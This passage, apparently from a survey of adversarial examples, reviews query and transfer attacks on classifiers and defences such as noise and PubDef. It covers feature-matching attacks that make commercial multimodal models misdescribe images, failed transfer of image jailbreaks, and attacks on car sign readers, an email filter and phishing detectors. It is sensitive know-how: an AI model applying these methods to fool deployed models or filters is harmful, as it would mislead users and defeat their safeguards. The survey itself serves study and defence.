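An operator can also make each answer less useful to an attacker. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add fresh Gaussian noise to every query before the model classifies it. Their analysis shows that the protection depends on the size of this noise relative to the changes the attacker makes to probe the model.

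Adding random noise to each query can hide the score differences that an NES attacker measures. On the linear cat-and-dog classifier, with 10,000 weights of ±0.01, an attacker who uses test changes of 0.001 sees a score difference of about 0.002 between paired queries. If the defender adds noise of 0.02 to each pixel, the noise alone makes the two scores differ by about 0.028. The attacker would have to repeat the pair about 200 times to average the noise down to the size of the real difference. The same noise barely changes the score of an honest user's cat image that scores +1. Larger test changes would help the attacker, but they measure the local slope less accurately on a nonlinear network.

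Real networks are more sensitive to noise than this example suggests. Sitawarin and colleagues measured how noise affects accuracy on CIFAR-10, using Square Attack with 100 and 1,000 queries. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

| Network and noise | Unaltered images | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, no noise | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary, noise of 0.01 | 92.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
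| Ordinary, noise of 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained, no noise | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained, noise of 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |

With noise of 0.02, about five brightness levels, the ordinary network resisted the attack almost as well as the adversarially trained one and was more accurate on unaltered images. But it misclassified about 7% more of its users' pictures than it did without noise, and users may get different answers for the same picture. The adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy when noise was added, so the two defences combine well.

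Returning only a label stops every attack that needs scores, including Square Attack and the basic form of NES. In 2018, this meant that targeted NES attacks needed far more queries, but the benefit has since shrunk. In Li and colleagues' tests without Blacklight, HopSkipJump needed 12,402 queries to reach the chosen ImageNet label using only returned labels, hardly more than the 11,201 that NES needed with scores. The two attacks used different norms to measure the change, so they are not exactly comparable, but hiding the scores is clearly no longer a strong barrier. It also deprives honest users of confidence values they could use to decide which answers to double-check.

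Chen et al. (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, still return scores but alter them slightly to lead the attacker's search in the wrong direction. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and 2,500 Square Attack queries, a network with altered scores kept 80.59% accuracy, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training. The method does not reduce accuracy and makes the reported confidence more reliable. But because the labels stay the same, it offers no protection against an attack that uses only labels.

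### Why these defences miss transfer attacks

A transfer attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model and may send the victim only one image, so a stateful detector has no earlier near-copy to match it with. Hiding or altering the victim's scores doesn't affect the attack, because the attacker never reads them. Random noise does little if the image is well past the decision boundary, which attackers can aim for on the surrogate.

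Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed combining stateful detection with a defence against transfer attacks. Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by putting the stateful detector Blacklight in front of an ensemble of three adversarially trained networks. The 2016 substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues never succeeded against this combination. This is only weak evidence for the combined defence, because the same attack also seldom worked on CIFAR-10 in tests by Shi and colleagues.

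### Training against public surrogates

PubDef is a training method for the case where the operator has already dealt with query attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues assume that the attacker can download any public model for the same task and run any known transfer attack on it, but cannot train or fine-tune a model. The defender can then make the likely attack images in advance. If xᵢ′ is the image that the i-th combination of public model and attack produces from x, PubDef looks for the network f that minimises

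E[ J(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ · J(f(xᵢ′), y) ],

where πᵢ is the weight given to that combination. Ordinary adversarial training attacks the network as it learns, so the images keep changing. Here they stay fixed, and the network only has to resist perturbations that suit other models. This takes less away from its accuracy on normal pictures. It is also faster, at about half the cost of adversarial training over 50 passes through the data.

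One possible defence is to train a separate network against each of four surrogates and choose among these networks at random. If the attacker and defender both used their best strategies, the defender would classify 73.0% of images correctly. A single network trained against all four surrogates did much better, with an accuracy of 90.4% to 96.3% depending on the surrogate.

The defender's choice of surrogates matters more than their number. The four used for CIFAR-10 were an ordinary model, a model trained to resist image corruptions such as blur, and two adversarially trained models, one with an ℓ∞ budget and one with an ℓ₂ budget. Leaving out the corruption-resistant model reduced accuracy under attack by 31.7 points, and leaving out the ℓ₂ model reduced it by 28.5. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered accuracy on unaltered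 images by about one point.

They then tested each defence against 264 untargeted attacks, made with 11 methods on 24 public models. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under the most successful attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
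| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

PubDef was trained only on PGD images from three or four of these models. Attacks outside its training reduced its accuracy more than those it was trained on, by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.6 points on ImageNet. Transferred perturbations evidently have more in common than the variety of methods suggests. Images made on four surrogates at once were no more effective than those made on the best single one. The tests date from 2023, however, before stronger transfer attacks such as OPS appeared.

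PubDef's protection is narrow. PGD with full access to the model reduces its accuracy to zero, and 1,000 Square Attack queries reduce it to 8.8% on CIFAR-10. Adding noise of 0.02 raises accuracy under Square Attack to 79.8% but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%.

The assumption that attackers use only public surrogates is more doubtful. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get past the defence by training a private surrogate. Training one once required a large labelled dataset, but Shi and colleagues showed that an image generator can now supply the training pictures. PubDef may therefore stop attackers who download a model and run a standard method, but its results do not show whether it would stop those who train their own.

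### Training settings that help against one attack or the other

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) asked whether an operator could gain protection just by changing ordinary training settings. They varied four of them. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and weight decay pulls the parameters toward zero. Momentum carries over part of the previous steps, and the batch size is the number of images used per step.

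Their transfer attack used ten surrogates trained with default settings, and their query attack was Square Attack with 500 queries. Both attacks were untargeted and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows a single ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four learning rates.

| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
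| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

Training with a lower learning rate made models more robust to transfer attacks but less robust to query attacks. The effects were largest in groups of three networks that each trained on a separate part of the data and averaged their outputs. For these groups, lowering the rate improved accuracy under transfer attacks by up to 64 percentage points, and raising it improved accuracy under query attacks by up to 28 points. Less weight decay, less momentum and larger batches also tended to help against transfer attacks, though less consistently.

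Zimmer and Karame explain the conflict by how smooth the loss is. A high learning rate tends to produce a network whose gradient changes slowly from one image to a nearby one. They cite an earlier result that the smallest change δ that raises the loss by c satisfies

‖δ‖ ≥ c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³,

where g is the gradient at the image and σ measures how sharply the loss curves. With a gradient of length 1 and c = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.08 when σ is 1 but only 0.02 when σ is 4. A smoother network can therefore force a query attacker to make larger changes. But its gradients also resemble those of other smooth networks. The median cosine with a surrogate's gradient was about 0.25 at high learning rates and close to zero at the lowest, so transferred images had less effect there.

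Part of the gain against transfer attacks may come from training the network less well. On ImageNet, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20% but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 69% to 47%. The study used only surrogates with default settings, so it did not test whether an attacker could find a closer match by training some with a low learning rate.

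The researchers then tried 100 combinations of settings for each arrangement of networks, looking for those that gave high accuracy both on unaltered images and under the more damaging of the two attacks. For comparison, the table includes the default settings and an adversarially trained network, whose figures are calculated from the differences the researchers report.

| CIFAR-10 victim | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
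| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network, default settings | 95% | 0% | 26–34% |
| One network, tuned | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Seven networks, all trained on the full data, tuned | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Five networks, each trained on a separate part, tuned | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarially trained network | 86% | 69% | 68% |

For the single network, the search kept a high learning rate of about 0.13. Its protection against transfer attacks came from batches eight times the default size and very little weight decay, which interfere less with protection against query attacks. Reducing weight decay alone from 0.0005 to 0.000002 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 27% and left accuracy under query attacks at 28%.

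One set of settings can therefore add protection against transfer attacks without losing much against query attacks, but it hardly improves a single network's resistance to queries. The default network's score varied between 26% and 34% across the study's experiments, so the tuned network's 30% is no clear gain. Using several networks helps more, but each query must then run through all of them. Tuning the single network also lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 8 points, nearly as much as adversarial training, which gave far better protection. The main saving is in training time, as the tuned settings needed an average of 41 passes through the data instead of 186. Adversarial training can take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model.

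## Targeted images against commercial multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

The classifiers in earlier sections choose from a fixed list of labels, so a targeted attacker can try to raise the score of one label. A multimodal model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 takes an image and a question as input and produces sentences. It has no score for a label such as "dog", and two correct descriptions of the same photograph may share few words. Attackers therefore choose a second photograph, the target image, and try to make the model describe the altered original as if it were that photograph.

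### Matching the features of a target image

In most multimodal models, an image encoder turns the pixels into lists of numbers called features, and a connector passes these to a language model, which writes the answer. An attacker cannot see a commercial model's encoder but can download public ones to use as surrogates, such as CLIP, a family of networks trained to match photographs with their captions.

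Let x be the original image, x_t the target image and fₘ(x) the features that the m-th public encoder computes for x. The attacker solves

minimise Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where D is a distance between features, such as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. The victim does not appear in the formula. The attacker hopes that if the altered image resembles the target in several public encoders, it will also resemble the target in the victim's encoder. This is an ensemble attack like those on classifiers, except that it compares features instead of probabilities.

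Suppose an encoder had only two features, one for animals and one for vehicles. A photograph of a cat has the features (1, 0) and one of a bus has (0, 1), so their cosine is 0 and D is 1. If a slight change to the cat photograph moves its features to (0.3, 0.9), the cosine with the bus rises to 0.95 and D falls to 0.05. A language model that receives these features will probably describe a bus, although a person still sees a cat. Real encoders have hundreds of features, few of which have such simple meanings.

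The simplest attacks match global features, which summarise the whole image in a single list. Two images can have similar summaries and still differ in most details. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, therefore added patch features, which describe small squares of the image separately. Their method, FOA-Attack, groups similar patches and pairs the groups in the altered image with those in the target so that the total distance is as small as possible. The altered image then has to match parts of the target as well as its general theme.

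Attackers also vary the view of the image during the attack, as they do against classifiers. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents M-Attack, which compares random crops. Of the versions tested, matching whole images instead brought the features on the surrogates closest to the target's, but it was the least successful against the commercial models because the perturbation had overfitted to the surrogates.

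### Results on eleven commercial models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its attack, IAU-FOA, makes two main changes to FOA-Attack. It loosens the pairing for groups of patches that have no good counterpart in the target, and it varies the image's brightness and colour balance.

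They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target images and set ε to 16/255. Each victim model described both the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. The table gives success rates for IAU-FOA and four earlier attacks. AnyAttack uses a trained network to generate the changes, M-Attack-v2 targets finer details than M-Attack, and MPCAttack combines features from different kinds of encoder.

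| Victim | AnyAttack | M-Attack | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 30.9% | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.4% | 31.2% | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5% | 21.9% | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8% | 42.5% | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | 53.5% | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
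| Average | 0.6% | 34.8% | 53.7% | 58.9% | 75.0% |

In August 2026 they repeated the test on five newer models with the three strongest attacks.

| Victim | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
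| Average | 41.7% | 45.2% | 66.7% |

IAU-FOA's average fell by 8.3 points from the first group to the second, mostly because GPT models, which were the hardest to fool, make up a third of the first group and three fifths of the second. If each company counts equally, the second average is about 72%, only 3 points below the first. The average against GPT models still fell from 68% to 59%, while the latest Gemini model was slightly easier to fool than its predecessors.

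IAU-FOA succeeded on an average of 86.3% of images across six open-weight models. Two of these models belong to the same family as one of the surrogates, which probably helped. The attack still succeeded on 82.1% of images against Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is not in the same family as any surrogate.

### Changes in the attacks and in the models

The attacks in the first table used the same surrogates and perturbation budget, and were tested on the same models and images with the same judge. The rise from 34.8% for M-Attack to 75.0% for IAU-FOA therefore reflects about a year and a half of progress in attack methods. In a smaller test with 100 pairs per model, IAU-FOA averaged 85.5%. It averaged 69.2% without the patch features and 67.5% without the brightness and colour changes, so both contribute substantially.

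It is harder to tell how much the models have changed. Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack in 2025 with the same threshold of 0.5, and the table compares their results with those from 2026. The 2025 tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, and the 2026 tests used the six models in the first table. Each figure is an average over the models from one company.

| Attack and year of test | GPT | Gemini | Claude |
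| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-Attack, 2025 | 61% | 45% | 7% |
| M-Attack, 2026 | 25% | 31% | 48% |
| FOA-Attack, 2025 | 76% | 53% | 14% |
| FOA-Attack, 2026 | 32% | 34% | 53% |

M-Attack's average over all the victims barely changed, from 36% to 35%, but its rates on individual models changed a lot, falling on GPT and Gemini and rising on Claude. The attacks used three surrogates in 2025 and five in 2026. Extra surrogates usually help an attacker, so the lower rates on GPT and Gemini most likely reflect changes in those models. The rate on Claude may have risen because newer Claude models are easier to fool, or because the two added encoders resemble Claude's encoder more closely than the original three did. The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations, and Claude's apparent resistance in 2025 may have been partly due to the choice of surrogates.

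AnyAttack also did worse on the newer models, falling from an average of 6.1% to 0.6%. The change of surrogates could have affected it differently, since its generator has to learn from them.

Models that reason at length before answering were no harder to fool. With a more lenient threshold of 0.3 and 100 images, M-Attack succeeded on 94% of images against OpenAI's o1 and 95% against GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the encoder has processed the picture. If the encoder's features indicate the wrong object, further reasoning about those features is unlikely to correct the error.

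### What counts as success

The threshold has a large effect on the reported rates. The 2025 study by Jia and colleagues scored the same attacks at several thresholds.

| Similarity required | M-Attack on GPT-4o | FOA-Attack on GPT-4o | FOA-Attack on Gemini 2.0 | FOA-Attack on Claude 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 94.8% | 86.7% | 28.4% |
| 0.5 | 60.3% | 75.1% | 53.4% | 11.9% |
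| 0.7 | 38.8% | 57.9% | 41.5% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 0.7% |

M-Attack's originally reported success rate on GPT-4o was 95%, measured on 100 images with a threshold of 0.3. On 1,000 images with a threshold of 0.5, the rate is 60.3%. Both figures are correct, but the higher threshold requires a closer match. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions that share a general theme score 0.3 to 0.5, and those with the "same subject but different perspectives or missing details" score 0.5 to 0.7. A 75% success rate at 0.5 therefore means that the victim model described roughly the subject the attacker wanted in three quarters of cases.

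Finer details of the target image appear in the model's description much less often. Li and colleagues gave each target image a few keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least one keyword for 82% of M-Attack's images, but every keyword for only 13%. FOA-Attack raised the share matching every keyword to 27%.

The instructions also tell the judge not to penalise extra information that does not contradict the other description. A caption could therefore count as a success if it mentions the target's subject and something from the original photograph, although the 25-word limit leaves little room for both.

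At the 2026 threshold of 0.5, the judge very rarely counts unrelated descriptions as matches. COA, an older attack in the same test, succeeded on only 0.1% of images across the six commercial models. Jia and colleagues also checked whether IAU-FOA succeeded mainly on photographs that already resembled their targets. The average CLIP similarity between original and target was 0.475 for successful attacks on the six models and 0.466 for failed ones, too small a difference to explain much.

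### How visible the change is

A budget of 16/255 can leave visible texture in smooth areas such as sky. Jia and colleagues measured the quality of three IAU-FOA images, which are too few to judge the whole set. The typical change in those images works out to about 7 brightness levels, and their structural similarity to the originals averaged 0.77, where 1 would mean identical images. The researchers did not test whether people notice the changes.

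With the threshold of 0.3, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 95% at a budget of 16/255 to 82% at 8/255 and 26% at 4/255. The corresponding rates were 78%, 46% and 11% on Gemini 2.0, and 29%, 5% and 1% on Claude 3.5. An attacker could therefore halve the budget to 8/255 and still usually succeed against GPT-4o, but not against the other two. IAU-FOA might do better at the smaller budgets, but its main results all use 16/255.

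### Cleaning the image first

An operator can try to remove the change before the image reaches the encoder. Jia and colleagues tested six ways to do this, using 100 image pairs per model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and reducing the bit depth rounds each colour channel to 16 levels. A median filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, and total-variation smoothing evens out small differences between neighbouring pixels. ComDefend and DISCO use trained networks to reconstruct a clean image. The table gives the average success rate on the first six commercial models.

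| Cleaning method | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.8% | 69.0% | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 55.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| Reduced bit depth | 50.8% | 60.5% | 77.8% |
| Total-variation smoothing | 49.5% | 56.7% | 73.7% |
| ComDefend | 37.0% | 39.3% | 61.8% |
| Median filter | 34.3% | 38.2% | 60.5% |
| DISCO | 29.7% | 38.2% | 58.7% |
| Average of the six | 42.8% | 49.5% | 68.8% |

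Cleaning the images prevented about a fifth of IAU-FOA's successes on average and a third of M-Attack-v2's. The median filter worked nearly as well as DISCO, which needs a trained network. With DISCO in place, IAU-FOA still succeeded on more than half of the images.

All three attacks scored about 10 points higher on these 100 pairs than on the full 1,000, so the smaller sample was evidently easier. The differences between rows are more reliable than the rates themselves. The test also does not measure how the cleaning affects honest users. A filter strong enough to blur the attack may also blur small print or distant objects.

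None of these attacks took the cleaning into account. An adaptive attacker could include a median filter among the varied views and look for a change that survives it, as Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defences they broke in 2018. The 68.8% is therefore better read as the success rate of an attacker who does not know about the defence.

### One change for many images

The attacks so far compute a separate change for every photograph. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, looked for a single change that would steer any photograph toward a given target. Their objective averages the feature distance over a set of photographs as well as over encoders:

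minimise Σₓ Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_t) ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The same δ now appears in every term, so its effect cannot depend on a shadow or an outline that happens to suit one picture. An attacker who has δ can alter another image just by adding δ to its pixel values.

For each of 100 targets, the researchers computed one change from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. At the threshold of 0.3, it succeeded on 61.7% of the new photographs with GPT-4o, 56.7% with Gemini 2.0 and 15.9% with Claude. On the 20 photographs used to compute it, the rates were 85.5%, 75.5% and 25.0%. With GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeded on 91.2% of the photographs it was optimised for, but on only 3.4% of new ones.

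Against GPT-4o, the success rate on new images rose from 9.0% when the change was computed from two photographs to 27.0% with five, 42.3% with ten and 61.7% with twenty. Over the same range, success on the photographs themselves fell from 95.0% to 85.5%. This is the usual overfitting trade-off, except that the change overfits to the photographs instead of the surrogate models.

These rates are not comparable with the 75.0% for IAU-FOA because they are based on a lower threshold. On GPT-4o, 61.7% of the similarity scores exceeded 0.3, but the average was 0.27, so at most about 45% can have reached 0.5, and the true share may be much smaller. GPT-4o's description matched all three keywords in only 9.9% of cases. A universal change can therefore often make the model describe the target's general theme, but seldom its details.

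### Wrong captions and wider control

All the tests above asked the victim model to describe an image. An attacker who succeeds controls how the model describes the image, but has less control over its behavior than a jailbreak would give. A jailbreak makes a model give harmful help that it would normally refuse, and image-based jailbreaks have transferred between models much less successfully than the attacks above.

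In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open models. They optimised each image to make the model give harmful answers to a set of harmful questions, rather than to match the features of a target image. The image always worked on the model it was made for, but had little or no effect on others. Optimising against eight models at once produced images that worked on all eight but still failed on every model outside the group.

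The images transferred only between nearly identical models. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the surrogate did not help. It also made no difference whether the language model had undergone safety training, so refusal training does not explain the failures. When two models started from identical parameters and one had extra training data, the score for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. An ensemble of eight such models brought transfer near its maximum, but few attackers would have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

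The difference between these results and the success of M-Attack and IAU-FOA probably comes from what the attacker optimises. Open models are not simply harder to fool, because IAU-FOA succeeded on 88.5% of images against LLaVA-1.6-7B, an open model similar in design to many that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. Take a network that computes features φ(x) and then an output w · φ(x). A second network uses features Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two give the same output for every image, since the Q and Q⁻¹ cancel, so any change to the pixels affects both equally. But suppose the attacker adds a change d directly to the features. The first output moves by w · d and the second by w · Qd. If Q is a random rotation, the second movement is as likely to be in the wrong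 direction as the right one. For the best d against the first network, its typical size is a fraction

√( 2 / (πH) )

of the first, where H is the number of features. With 4,096 features, that is about 1.2%.

They argue that an image affects the language model inside a multimodal model much as a direct change to its features would. Each model learns its own connector, so features that push one language model toward a harmful answer may not have that effect on another. But text enters different models in the same form. In their experiments, text jailbreaks made on two open multimodal models transferred to 14 others, with success rates from 0% to 100%.

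The same algebra suggests why feature matching can still work. If an altered image has the same features as the target photograph, φ(x′) = φ(x_t), then multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ leaves them equal for any invertible Q. Real encoders differ by more than an invertible matrix and the match is never exact, so some attacks fail. But every good multimodal model can describe ordinary photographs, so matching the features of one moves the altered image's features toward a region where different models respond similarly. A jailbreak image is not matched to an ordinary photograph, and nothing in training makes different models respond to it in the same way.

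This explanation fits the evidence, but the studies also differ in their surrogates, victims and scoring. Running both attacks with the same surrogates against the same victims would be a firmer test. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had largely failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, but they did not claim that none exist.

An attacker might instead use a picture of written instructions as the target image, hoping the victim model would follow them. This looks difficult at present, because the attack would have to convey the instructions word for word, and even FOA-Attack conveyed all the keywords in only about a quarter of cases. The 75.0% result in the 2026 test is not evidence that such an attack would work, because the target images in that test were ordinary photographs.

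## Attacks on systems in use

The researchers who attacked Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision sent pictures directly to a model and read its output. In a car or an email filter, the model is one part of a larger system, and an outsider may never see its output. An attack that fools the model can still fail against the whole system.

### Stickers on road signs

Many new cars read road signs with a camera and show them to the driver. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system of this kind. Later road tests each covered one vehicle model, until Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They list five candidate models, from Tesla, Toyota, Nissan, Mazda and Hyundai, but don't say which four they tested, to protect the manufacturers.

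Researchers studied hiding attacks, in which stickers on a sign keep a car from recognising it. They made the sticker patterns using public surrogate models. People can see the stickers, so these attacks have no ℓ∞ budget like those used in attacks on photographs.

The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because none had public code. With the original papers' surrogates, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in its paper), SIB 84.5% (60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (98.8%). The researchers then ran each attack on two surrogate detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. One car could recognize only stop signs, two could recognize only speed-limit signs and one could recognize both, which made five pairs of car and sign. With three attacks and two surrogates, that gave 30 combinations.

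The researchers drove each car past the signs at 5 miles per hour on a rooftop car park, three times per combination. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car displayed every unaltered sign. The table shows how many of the five car-and-sign pairs each attack succeeded on.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Made on YOLO v5 | Made on Faster R-CNN |
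| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign reader, and both worked on all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates did not predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest published rate and had reportedly fooled a commercial car before, but it failed against all four cars. RP2 had the lowest published rate and succeeded once.

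The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by the five candidate brands but tested only four models, so the true share is probably much smaller.

### Cars that remember a sign

Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low success rate. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops a detection within about three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

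Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Suppose a car gets ten independent chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and stickers on the sign prevent recognition 90% of the time at each chance. The attack's average success rate is 90%, but the sign stays hidden for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Memory makes it easier to get a car to see a sign that isn't there, because the attack only has to work once. A fake sign with a 10% chance of working at each of ten independent chances works at least once 65% of the time.

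The researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks by this stricter rule. Some had published success rates of roughly 50% to 90%, but their rates fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

The road tests are weaker evidence for this explanation. All six attacks failed against the stop-sign reader of the one car without a memory, and the only car that any attack fooled had a memory. Differences between the cars' models and the surrogates could explain the failures just as well. Only one car lacked a memory, so the results cannot separate the two causes.

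The low speed may also have helped the cars detect the signs. At 5 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. A faster car has less time to detect the sign even once, so hiding attacks might succeed more often in normal traffic.

### Proofpoint's email filter

In 2019, researchers found that Proofpoint Email Protection, an email filter for companies, wrote numerical scores into message headers, the technical lines that travel with an email. They used these scores to train a copy of the scoring model and learned from the copy what makes an email score well. An attacker could use this knowledge to write malicious emails that receive better scores, according to *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database. OpenCVE's *CVE 2019 20634* links to the researchers' slides from DerbyCon,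 a security conference.

The method resembles the substitute attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, but here the attacked system was a commercial product protecting customers. The exposed scores also gave more information than labels would have.

Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), the company confirmed that the problem affected all versions of Email Protection, but only through an older spam engine called MLX. The copied score was an intermediate value that MLX did not use directly to block spam, and MLX and its scores were not used to detect viruses or malware. Most customers also used a newer engine that updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. Proofpoint said this engine was not susceptible to the technique.

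Proofpoint recommended a setting that keeps the scores from reaching outsiders. It added that customers could remove the header altogether without making the filter less effective.

It rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The rating is based on a slight loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leaked scores but not any unwanted email that might get through. Its components also record that working attack code existed.

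Proofpoint's strongest point is that an email has to pass several detectors, so a good score from one does not guarantee delivery. Its point about updates is less certain. The company changed its spam rules every five minutes, which would gradually make a copy less accurate, but adversarial examples often transfer between models that differ far more than two versions of the same filter. Proofpoint did not measure how quickly a copy would become useless. The case shows that outsiders could copy part of a deployed filter and improve an email's score, but not how many malicious emails would have reached an inbox.

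### Phishing pages that a detector could not classify

Researchers carried out the Proofpoint attack. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), some of whom work at companies including Meta and Norton, argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial defences a low priority.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from its deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector had been uncertain about 9,000 phishing pages. They reported that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known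 for decades.

Phishers can use such tricks without knowing anything about the model. For example, leaving a brand's logo off a fake login page gives a detector that compares pages by appearance less to match. In the 2023 talk *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, listed under Robust Intelligence, two of the researchers behind the paper described 11 evasion tactics that phishers were using.

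Researchers have interpreted the 9,000 pages differently. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites them as evidence that attackers are turning to adversarial techniques, though these techniques are based on the attackers' knowledge of phishing. But a page can differ from the training data without being designed to evade a detector, so the 9,000 pages may not all be deliberate evasions.

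The way the company selected the pages also limits what those pages can show about optimised attacks. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* that the detector measures how closely a page resembles the websites of known brands. It treats an unknown page as phishing if the resemblance is strong and as harmless if it is weak. Pages in between, including the 9,000 uncertain ones, go to a queue for staff to check.

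An attacker who could compute a good adversarial example would push the page well past the detector's threshold, as Carlini and Wagner did with their margin κ. The page would then be classified as harmless and never reach the queue. The sample is therefore good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but it leaves out the most successful attacks of any kind.

A phishing page also has to deceive a person, which limits how much the attacker can change. Draganovic and colleagues judged most of the pages from the company's queue to be "poorly crafted". They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Most participants recognised some of the pages as fakes, but a few well-made ones deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts.

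### Why missing reports prove little

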